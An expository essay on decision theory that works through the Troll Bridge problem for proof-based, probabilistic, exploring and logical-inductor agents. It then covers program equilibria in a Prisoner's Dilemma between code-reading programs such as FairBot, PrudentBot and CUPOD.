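Demski also illustrated the mistake with a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that poor players would bungle a four-move checkmate. She concludes that she will bungle the checkmate if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. She has rejected the move because of what it would suggest about her, even though she has seen that it wins. Demski thinks a player should work out what a move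 leads to before deciding that it would be insane. Otherwise, she may avoid moves that look insane only because she avoids them.

His opponent in the discussion wasn't convinced. If a player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were poor, she has good reason to expect more mistakes today. She should then be especially careful about moves that look very good to weak players but are very bad. She could also work this out before making any poor moves.

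Demski conceded that it makes sense to predict bad moves after a bad-looking one if there is an independent reason to think the move looks bad. He still rejects a circular version, in which the move is bad because the player will play badly afterwards, and she will play badly because the move was bad.

He also allowed that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly. It never takes risks and can't know that crossing is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong with it. This may give it an independent reason to be suspicious of crossing. He came to think that the discussion should focus on agents that can take calculated risks and so lack that reason. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) he still calls the problem "real and concerning", and the agents he criticises there follow EDT.

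For the proof-based agent, the defenders seem to me to need only the implication to be true, and it is. Demski's argument against using the implication as a counterfactual doesn't require it to be false.

### What an observer can infer

Another commenter proposed that the agent's inference is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause, not what else crossing would imply. Demski replied that this was the problem he had been pointing at.

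Eisenstat identifies the step where the two kinds of reasoning differ. In line 3 of the longer proof, we infer from the agent's crossing that its search succeeded. This is "causally backwards", because the search makes the agent cross. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed.

Causal models avoid such steps, because setting an action directly changes our beliefs about its effects but not about its causes. If we could do this in Troll Bridge, we could suppose that the agent crosses without changing our opinion about PA. Anyone who was nearly sure that PA is consistent would then be nearly sure that crossing brings 10. Eisenstat says we don't yet have a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

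Considering only what an action causes would be too restrictive as a general rule, because a CDT agent does this in Newcomb's problem, where it holds the forecast fixed and loses the million. The forecast depends on the agent's choice, whereas in Troll Bridge the agent's choice depends on what PA proves. We can't determine from an implication between two sentences which of them depends on the other. An adequate theory of logical counterfactuals would have to let the forecast vary with the choice while holding the consistency of PA fixed.

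One suggestion in the comments was to add this information by ordering sentences by logical causation. The agent would then accept only proofs in which its action brings about the utility, and reject proofs that reason from the action back to its causes. Nobody in the discussion worked out how to construct this ordering.

The commenter who suggested it also worried that such a rule might forbid good reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and crossing brings 10. This reasoning goes backwards from the action to the proof, though its conclusion is correct. But the agent doesn't need the backward step. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent here to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it without mentioning the agent.

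Next the commenter asked about a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross. The reply was that this isn't enough information to determine whether the agent should cross. Suppose the agent knows that the bridge is unsafe and that it won't cross. It then knows that the bridge is safe if and only if it crosses, since both halves are false, but staying off the bridge is still right. Now suppose instead that an engineer strengthens the bridge whenever she predicts that the agent will cross. The same "if and only if" is true, but the agent should cross.

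### The agent's default action

Stuart Armstrong suspected that the result depended too much on the details of the agent's code. The last line of the program returns "stay". He argued that if it returned "cross" instead, the agent might cross without proving anything, and we could no longer infer from a crossing that PA is inconsistent.

This change makes no difference for the agent listed above. PA can prove from the definition of U() alone that staying brings 0, so the fourth test always succeeds if the agent reaches it, and the last line never runs. Armstrong also proposed a more general agent that tries every possible utility from highest to lowest, checks every action at each one, and has a default that never matters. He thought this agent would escape the proof. Demski checked the cases and found that the proof still applied, and Armstrong agreed.

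The default matters more for agents with fewer tests. Eisenstat's agent has only one, so if its default were action 1, it would take action 1 whatever it proved, and it would get 10.

A more reasonable agent might cross by default and stay only if PA proves that crossing brings −10. This agent stays too, because of a spurious proof like the one in the five-and-ten problem. If PA proved that crossing brings −10, the agent would stay, which would make "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" vacuously true. The spurious proof would exist even if there were no troll under the bridge.

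Demski replies to Armstrong that it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default, because we would then need a way to choose the default in advance for every problem, and he doesn't see how we could. He also proposes changing the problem to suit the agent, using a troll that blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses because it has reached its default.

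Demski said he hadn't checked this version in detail, but the proof is a small extension of the original. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses. If it crosses because of a proof that crossing brings 10, the same steps as before show that PA is inconsistent. If it crosses by default, the troll blows up the bridge for that reason. Crossing brings −10 in both cases, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing brings −10.

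With this troll, Demski can no longer object that the agent reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, because the explosion might have the other cause. He can still object that the agent uses a circular argument to conclude that crossing is bad because it would indicate the agent's own insanity.

But the new troll makes the problem less fair. The original troll needs to know only whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent. The new one also needs to know which line of the agent's code produced the action, so two agents that both cross can get different results. The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't cover such problems, and failing one is weaker evidence that an agent reasons badly.

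## Troll Bridge for an agent that weighs probabilities and learns

The proof-based agent's refusal to cross is understandable, since it can't prove that crossing is safe. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a proof, because it can judge that its logic is probably sound and accept a small chance of an explosion. Demski argues in *Troll Bridge* that an EDT agent of this kind still refuses to cross, however little it would lose in an explosion.

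### The probabilistic agent and its troll

Let P(cross) be the agent's probability that it will cross. The agent's probabilities respect logic, meaning they are zero for any sentence PA can refute. Expected utility is undefined for an action of probability zero, so the agent uses a version of the chicken rule and immediately takes any such action.

```
def A():
    if P(cross) == 0: return cross
    if P(stay) == 0:  return stay
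    if E[U | cross] > E[U | stay]: return cross
    return stay

def U():
    if A() == cross and P(cross) == 0: return -10
    if A() == cross: return 10
    return 0
```

This troll blows up the bridge if the first line of the agent's code makes the agent cross. That counts as a dumb reason to cross, since the agent hasn't compared the two actions. The troll doesn't check whether PA is consistent.

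The agent's theory can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose □(cross → U = −10), so that PA proves that crossing brings −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, either P(cross) = 0 or crossing has the higher expected utility.
4. Crossing can't have the higher expected utility. By line 1, PA refutes "the agent crosses and U is not −10", so the agent gives that sentence probability zero and expects −10 from crossing. PA also proves that staying brings 0.
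5. So P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Dropping the supposition in line 2 gives cross → U = −10.
7. Dropping the supposition in line 1 gives □(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).
8. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ cross → U = −10.

The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, and it stays. If PA is sound and the agent gives some probability to everything PA can't refute, the first line of its code never applies, so the agent doesn't have the only fault that could cause the explosion it is avoiding.

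Demski breaks ties in favour of staying because this leaves fewer cases to check. For an agent that crosses on ties, he has the troll punish tied crossings as well. The original troll seems to be enough for this agent too, since the two actions have values of −10 and 0 in line 4 and so can't tie.

### What the risk should be worth

The agent has a fault if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and in this example it thinks there is a 1% chance that it has this fault. If crossing had no bearing on that chance, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. If the loss from an explosion were also reduced to 0.000001, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001, or about 9.9, and the agent should cross unless it thought a fault was more than 99.99999% likely.

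But the proof also works with −0.000001 in place of −10, because line 4 requires only that an explosion be worse than staying. So the agent values crossing at −0.000001 and stays, giving up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss ten million times smaller.

The agent can still believe that the chance of a fault is 1%. But it has proved that it crosses only if it has the fault, so the chance of a fault conditional on crossing is 100%. EDT uses only the conditional probability in its calculation.

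One reader blamed the refusal on the proof-based agent's excessive caution, and expected an agent with probabilities to cross if it wanted the prize enough. Another thought that an agent 99% confident in its own consistency would cross because the odds were good. Demski replies to both that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of the conclusion once it sees the proof. He says the risk ought to be worth taking for some payoffs ranked in the same order. For this agent there are none, so he criticises its action here as well as its reasoning. As with the proof-based agent, he can do so without denying that the implication is true.

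### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The agent puts the chance of a fault at 1% overall but 100% conditional on crossing. This resembles the smoking lesion problem, where few people have the lesion but many smokers do. Philosophers have long used that problem to separate EDT from CDT, though Demski doubts that it does.

In 2021, Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, discussed decision theory with Demski, Scott Garrabrant and others, and Rob Bensinger published the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Carlsmith asked for a case in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT give different advice, and Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion. Demski replied that even EDT and CDT act the same way in that case, though he warned that this was not the standard view. He said one has to turn to Troll Bridge to make the two types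 of theory really differ, because EDT fails there and variants of FDT will often succeed.

The usual argument that EDT permits smoking is the tickle defence, which Garrabrant mentions. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to do so, and 80% of people with the urge have the lesion, whether or not they give in. An EDT agent who notices her urge puts her chance of having the lesion at 80% before she decides. Smoking wouldn't change that estimate, so she smokes, as a CDT agent would.

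The same defence can reassure the smoker, but it fails in Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent could inspect its own probabilities and become certain that it doesn't have the fault. It is also certain that it crosses only if it has the fault, so it would become certain that it will stay. Then P(cross) would be 0, and the chicken rule would make it cross. Its certainty would therefore give it the fault, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

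If a decision theory's counterfactuals are independent of its conditional probabilities, an agent using it could keep the chance of a fault at 1% when it supposes that it crosses, and would then value crossing at about 9.9. A variant of FDT would presumably succeed this way, if someone found the missing method for building its counterfactuals.

Garrabrant thought it was easy to separate EDT from CDT when agents update on what they observe, and gave the example of XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there was no disaster, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent doesn't, because paying can't prevent the disaster. This difference disappears if the agent chooses a policy before any letter arrives, since neither policy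 makes the disaster more or less likely.

So Demski's claim is too strong for agents that update, though Carlsmith had asked about agents that don't. For those, Garrabrant said, one has to "cheat" by giving the agent strange, non-Bayesian beliefs. He added that, unfortunately, all agents have such beliefs, so the question remains. He thought that EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, and that CDT is uglier but gives the same answers in ideal conditions. But no agent that is part of its world is in ideal conditions, and he thought CDT's structure might work better when an agent has strange beliefs.

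Demski also described how EDT and CDT could come to agree in Newcomb's problem through experience. If the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does, an EDT agent learns to one-box. A CDT agent does too, on some contentious assumptions about how it learns causes, because it can't run an experiment showing that its choice has no effect on the box. If the agent knows its own choice at least as well as the predictor does, an EDT agent learns nothing new from the forecast about the link between choice and box, so both agents learn to two-box.

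### When a weak-looking move is evidence of weak play

In Demski's queen sacrifice example, a player rejects a move that forces checkmate, reasoning that only poor players would make it. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this kind of inference is fair and when it is circular.

Suppose the player completes the checkmate 90% of the time on a good day and 20% of the time on a bad one, while a quiet move wins 60% of the time on any day. The sacrifice is better if the chance of a good day exceeds about 57%. If she puts that chance at 80%, the sacrifice wins 76% of the time and she should play it. If she has just made two blunders and lowers her estimate to 30%, the sacrifice wins only 41% of the time and she should play the quiet move. This inference is fair because her evidence comes from moves she has already made.

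Now suppose she has made no blunders and still puts the chance of a good day at 80%, but assumes that only someone having a bad day would sacrifice a queen. Conditional on the sacrifice, she expects to win 20% of the time, so she doesn't sacrifice it. If she reasons this way on all her good days, she will sacrifice only on bad ones, and her assumption will be true only because she relied on it.

Demski's opponent in the discussion gave a subtler case, in which the move itself is good evidence about later moves. Three parts of a player's mind vote on each move, with weights the player doesn't know. One part likes moving big pieces, one plays sound chess, and one tries to win given what the other two will do. Moves A and B both begin a promising gambit that the first part would later ruin, while move C is safer. The first part gives B a little support and A none. If B wins the vote, the first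 part probably has a large weight and will ruin the gambit, so the third part is right to vote for A and against B. The weights influence both the present move and later ones, whatever the player thinks about them.

Demski accepted this. He also agreed that a rule of thumb may count against a move and even outweigh some evidence for it. He objected only to circular inference.

When asked for a chess problem that worked like Troll Bridge, Demski suggested making the opponent the troll. The opponent can read the player's source code and defeats a particular strategy only if the player chose it for a dumb reason. The probabilistic agent facing this opponent has made no blunders that would give it an independent reason to distrust itself. Even if it had, Demski says, it should not be 100% certain that the strategy will fail.

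### From the chicken rule to random exploration

It seems that the agent could just cross and find out that the bridge is safe. One way to arrange this is to let it play many rounds and make it cross occasionally at random. But random crossing is a close relative of the chicken rule, as Demski shows with four rules for taking an action a:

- **Proof:** if the agent proves that it won't take a, it takes a.
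- **Zero probability:** if P(a) = 0, it takes a.
- **Low probability:** if P(a) is below some small number ε, it takes a.
- **Random exploration:** it takes a at random with probability ε.

If the agent gives probability zero to exactly those sentences it can refute, the proof rule and the zero-probability rule are the same. The low-probability rule extends them to actions the agent almost never takes, because its estimates for those actions are defined but likely to be poor. This rule also makes the agent unpredictable to itself, since the agent does something else whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do. Random exploration has the same effect but uses an outside source of randomness.

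The rules differ in how often they apply. An agent with a sound theory never has to act on a proof that it won't take an action, but an exploring agent does take the risky actions. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal as an example of an action nobody should try at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that exploration also gives an agent two possible reasons for taking the same action. The agent may cross because crossing has the higher expected utility or because it is exploring, and a troll can treat the two cases differently.

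An exploring agent for Troll Bridge might use the following code in each round.

```
def A():
    with small probability: toss a coin to choose cross or stay
    if P(cross) == 0: return cross
    if P(stay) == 0:  return stay
    return the action with the higher expected utility, ties at random
```

The matching troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing in a particular round brings −10, but crosses anyway. It knows that staying brings 0, so it can't have chosen crossing as the better option. Either it was exploring or it had assigned probability zero to crossing, which Demski treats as a sign that PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing brings −10. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10, and by Löb's theorem the agent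 can prove it.

In Troll Bridge, the agent sees only explosions when it explores, so exploration doesn't give it the intended evidence against such proofs. The proof works because of how the troll responds to exploration. Demski calls this a catch-22, because an agent without the chicken rule and exploration would be open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which he considers much more common.

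### Learners that do not reason about proofs

A reinforcement learner estimates from experience how much reward each action brings and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. A typical one does no logical reasoning, so it doesn't need the chicken rule, but it does explore. The troll can punish exploratory crossings, and the agent may then never learn to cross.

Whether this happens depends on what the learner first expects from crossing. Suppose it explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it starts out optimistic, it also crosses in the other 98% of rounds, so its crossings average (98 × 10 − 1 × 10)/99, or about 9.8, and it keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, so every crossing yields −10 and it keeps staying off the bridge in the other rounds.

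Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why both habits can last. Learners that act on estimated values can converge to a policy only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal given that the learner follows that policy. Both habits are ratifiable here, because crossing turns out well for learners that usually cross and badly for learners that usually stay.

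Demski doesn't count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, because the optimist gets across, whereas the logical agents refuse to cross regardless of their prior beliefs. He considers a harsher troll that also punishes any crossing not justified by a record of successful crossings. No learner can start such a record, so they all fail, but nobody would call them irrational for avoiding something that hurts every time they try it. He writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that there is nothing the agent can do in this case, whereas in the original problem it seems that the agent could cross safely.

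*Musings on Exploration* uses similar examples to argue that Troll Bridge is unfair in general. Some learners add a bonus to the value of actions they know little about, and a troll can punish any crossing for which the bonus is large. A troll could even punish a person for thinking that she feels like doing something unusual to see what happens. The post concludes that we shouldn't demand good results in a problem that sabotages randomised trials, since they are one of the best ways to learn what causes what.

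This is a reasonable defence of learners that have to explore, but a weaker one of the probabilistic agent at the start of this section, which never explores and has never seen an explosion.

### An agent that has not found every proof

However, that agent knows every consequence of PA, which no real reasoner does. A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected on these grounds to line 4 of the proof, which goes from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent expects crossing to be bad". A limited agent may not have found the proof, so it could still expect crossing to go well, and cross.

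The reader saw that letting □ mean "the agent's search finds a proof" would restore line 4. But such a search proves only finitely many sentences, so the reader argued that it can't contain PA and that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski agreed that □ must have this meaning, but pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem. That version needs extra assumptions here, because a bounded search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

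The objection therefore shows that a limited agent may cross as long as it hasn't found the argument. Demski expects the same of a logical inductor, but thinks it will eventually stop crossing.

### A logical inductor that crosses and then stops

A logical inductor works like a betting market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays a dollar if its sentence is true. The share's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the sentence. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences, and the traders learn from it.

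Demski considers an agent that uses such an inductor, explores occasionally, and faces a long sequence of troll bridges. He claims that the agent may cross for a long time, reliably earning 10 and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until one day it finds the Löbian proof and stops. He leaves out the proof of this claim because it is more complicated than the others.

Nobody seems to have published a complete proof. The closest thing is a sketch in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Demski says he hasn't checked it in detail and credits it mainly to Eisenstat. The agent in the sketch is much like Dai's later version of UDT. For round n, it runs the inductor for a short time f(n), chooses a policy, and lets the policy consult the inductor's later beliefs. The agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing normally, and 0 for crossing while exploring.

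1. Suppose that by time f(n) the theorem prover has proved that crossing in round n brings 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in round n. Either it is exploring or its chosen policy tells it to cross.
3. If n is large enough, the inductor's beliefs at time f(n) already take account of proofs like this, so the chosen policy is to stay. The agent must therefore be exploring, and crossing brings 0.
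4. So for every large enough n, a proof that crossing brings 0 would make it true.
5. By a version of Löb's theorem, crossing brings 0 in every round with a large enough n.

The earlier safe crossings don't contradict line 5, because they happened when n was still too small. A long record of safe crossings can therefore fail to protect the agent.

The same design does well in Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent has chosen. In Troll Bridge, a small f(n) only delays the agent's refusal to cross. Demski says that as long as f keeps growing, the agent will eventually see the proof.

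Paul Christiano doubted the sketch. He thought "large enough" and Löb's theorem needed very careful handling, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth were determined to cross. Demski answered with a version of the inductor in which a sentence's probability jumps to 100% once the theorem prover has proved it. In that version, he said, the trader would lose its influence as soon as the proof appeared. He said he would be surprised if the ordinary version behaved very differently, but agreed that someone should check.

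*Passing Troll Bridge*, posted a few months later, examines both versions and concludes that the one with the jump probably does stop crossing. In the ordinary version, a trader that bets on a proved sentence can't lose, so the algorithm places no limit on how many shares it buys. Its purchases can outweigh those of all the other traders and make the agent believe whatever has a proof. The Löbian argument depends on this link from proof to belief, so the ordinary version apparently can stop crossing too.

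The post then describes a modified version in which each trader can trade only a limited number of shares at a time. One rich trader buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. Staying is worth 0.5 on the post's scale, so these purchases keep the value of crossing slightly higher than that of staying. Traders who sell at 51 cents lose 49 cents a share each time the bridge holds, which is nearly always, so they should run out of money before the rich trader does. A proof that crossing is bad would not be enough to change the agent's mind, so line 3 of Demski's sketch fails and no such proof appears.

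The result depends on choosing the right initial traders, on the theorem prover not reporting explosions sooner than successes, and on a conjecture about gamblers with unequal funds. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it. The post calls the design "horribly hacky". Demski grants that an agent reasoning logically "with some looseness" can escape the proof, but regards this as luck.

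High confidence in proved sentences may also be too weak for Löb's theorem to apply. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* notes that the theorem fails if □φ means "φ has a probability of at least 0.95". With ordinary provability, the agent can combine proofs of X and X → Y into a proof of Y. But if X and X → Y each have a probability of 0.95, Y may have a probability of only 0.90, so uncertainty can grow with each step of the argument. Demski's claim about ordinary logical inductors is therefore plausible but unproved.

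### Stopping before the proof

If finding the proof causes the problem, perhaps the agent should avoid finding it. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* said he would tell himself that he is generally reasonable, conclude that crossing should be fine, and then stop thinking about it. He proposed giving an agent an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it would evaluate every so often in the usual EDT way.

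Demski asked how the agent would decide to stop thinking. If it stops because it has seen the proof, it is too late. The proof is also short, so the agent may find it before it first considers stopping. The agent also can't stop very early, because its first beliefs are usually poor. If it wrongly decides that a line of thought is harmful, it never pursues the thought that would correct the mistake. He added that ordinary EDT can't stop partway, since it has to finish calculating its expectations before it acts. The proposal therefore needs a different theory that specifies how much to think, and finding one is the unsolved problem of logical updatelessness.

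The commenter then suggested that an agent that finds a Troll Bridge proof could restore its beliefs from before the search and mark that line of thought as forbidden. An agent that did this with every piece of bad news would delude itself, so he would let the agent choose its own rule for when to roll back. He also pointed out that the original proof might not apply to such an agent. If it crosses, the reason may be that it deliberately avoided the argument, and the troll has no obvious reason to punish that.

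Demski agreed that there were many things to try, but he doubted that rolling back restores ignorance. An agent returned to exactly its earlier state would think the same thoughts again. The agent might also use the mark that prevents this to work out what it was trying to forget.

Even a perfect rollback can be harmful. In Demski's example, Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers the scheme. An agent that discovers it and then rolls back no longer knows which action to take, and Omega punishes it anyway.

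## A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In Troll Bridge, Löb's theorem keeps an agent off a safe bridge. Between two programs that can read each other's code, the same theorem can produce cooperation. Suppose each of two players submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and both then choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

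| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Players who treat each other's move as fixed therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. His example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who replaces her copy gets at most 1. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works.

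A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move. This works against a program that always cooperates. But two programs that both copy would run each other forever, like the two Forecasters in Chicken, unless they played a default move after reaching a step limit.

### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the simulation with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot works as follows:

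```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Both cooperate, as Slepnev first proved, although it looks as though neither can go first and so both will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a very long but finite search would do, and none of them gave the right answer for a valid reason. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

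1. ⊢ □B → A. By the first program's code, a proof of B makes it cooperate.
2. ⊢ □A → B. The same holds for the second program.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 1 to 3.
5. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Lines 1 and 2 depend only on what the programs do, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal theories, as long as both theories contain a common theory strong enough for this argument.

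The argument doesn't work for mutual defection. A proof that both programs defect would make them defect only if PA didn't also prove that they cooperate. PA can't rule out a proof that they cooperate, because it can't prove its own consistency.

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent does too, so if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. A player facing FairBot therefore gets 2 if both programs cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only hers cooperates. She gets 2, the most she can get, by submitting FairBot herself, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium.

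Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. A causal decision theorist might say that one of them should print D, because this has no effect on the other's screen and would earn 3 instead of 2. But no program can get 3 from FairBot, so the argument relies on a logically impossible outcome.

FairBot never compares its two actions, and its code doesn't include the payoffs. The player who submits it makes the comparison, which she can do without counterpossibles by supposing that she had submitted a different program and her opponent had read different code.

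### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that this is foolish rather than decent. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate into something much nastier, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, by not mutating. Nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

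Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if both of the following conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. (PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.)

The table gives the payoff to the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
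|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does as well as FairBot against the other three programs and gains 1 against CooperateBot. Its second condition needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so no such proof exists if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which leaves only the first condition, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots, and two PrudentBots do too.

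The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how the other program treats it. The test puts a different program in PrudentBot's place, so PrudentBot doesn't have to suppose that its own code returns something else. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this general kind need a test like this, because a program that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot.

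But the test can mislead. JustBot cooperates with any program that PA proves will cooperate with FairBot. JustBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot, even though JustBot's move doesn't depend on how PrudentBot treats it. A program that cooperated with FairBot and no other program would get 3 by defecting against JustBot.

### Proof length and search budget

These programs search proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Critch gives FairBot a budget of k characters, so that it considers only proofs that fit within the budget. Write □[n]P for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. His bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

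If ⊢ "for all k, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k)", then for some number K, ⊢ "for all k > K, p(k)".

The proof system must be able to describe every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. A proof of p(k) would make p(k) true if it had at most f(k) characters, and f(k) must grow faster than e(c log k) for every constant c, where e(n) is the number of characters the system needs to verify one of its own n-character proofs. Critch expects e(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

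For two FairBots with budget k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) can be k itself. The logarithm appears because the proof has to mention k, and the number of digits in k grows as log k. A budget of a trillion characters can be written in 40 binary digits, and the rest of the argument is the same for every k, so the proof easily fits once k is large. If k is too small for the proof, both programs defect.

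Proof length and budget therefore determine whether one program can predict another. With a very small budget, FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates doesn't fit in the budget. Having a larger budget than the opponent does no harm, unlike in Agent Simulates Predictor. Critch proves that FairBots with different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough. In Critch's version, each program's budget also grows with the length of its opponent's code, since proofs about longer programs tend to be longer.

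FairBot also defects when an opponent's code is too tangled for it to find a proof of cooperation, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, regard this as an advantage because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

A short proof can still take a long time to find, since a search through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish almost immediately.

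A program whose search fails is harder to predict. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof that a search has failed may not fit within that search's own length limit. In its example, which resembles the chicken rule, a program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, and otherwise it defects. If there were such a proof, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proved statement false, so a sound system has no such proof. The search therefore fails and the program defects. A proof that it defects because its search failed must be longer than k characters, since otherwise the search would have found it.

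This is a problem for PrudentBot, which has to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues consider a bounded PrudentBot that uses one proof system and one budget for both conditions. Whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on an open question about how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradictions. It cooperates with both if the required proofs fit within the budget. Otherwise it defects against both, and they defect too. A much larger budget for the second condition might avoid the problem, since a system can verify any finite search step by step.

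### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which reverses FairBot's rule. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. When k is 10, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot and gets 0, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than 10 characters. When k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

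Two copies of CUPOD with the same large budget defect against each other. One might expect them to cooperate, because neither defects without a proof and there seems to be nothing for such a proof to start from. Critch and colleagues call this mistaken expectation the "no-proof conjecture". Let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD with budget k defects against a copy of itself".

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.
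2. CUPOD finds the proof and, by its code, defects. So p(k) is true.
3. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves □[k]p(k) → p(k) for all k.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it proves p(k) for every large enough k.
5. For large k, the proof fits within the budget. Both copies find it and defect.

Two arguments for the conjecture fail because of Löb's theorem. The first is that a proof of defection would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to its own provability. The second argument is that cooperation and defection both seem consistent with the code, so no short proof could favour either. But CUPOD defects if a proof of defection exists and cooperates otherwise. Löb's theorem can supply such a proof but can't show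 that none exists, so it favours defection.

Two FairBots get 2 each but two CUPODs get only 1 each, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Exchanging C and D in FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code, so the two programs should make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one to defect. Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by using a proof system in which exchanging C and D turns any proof into another proof of the same length. In that system, FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0 for any common budget.

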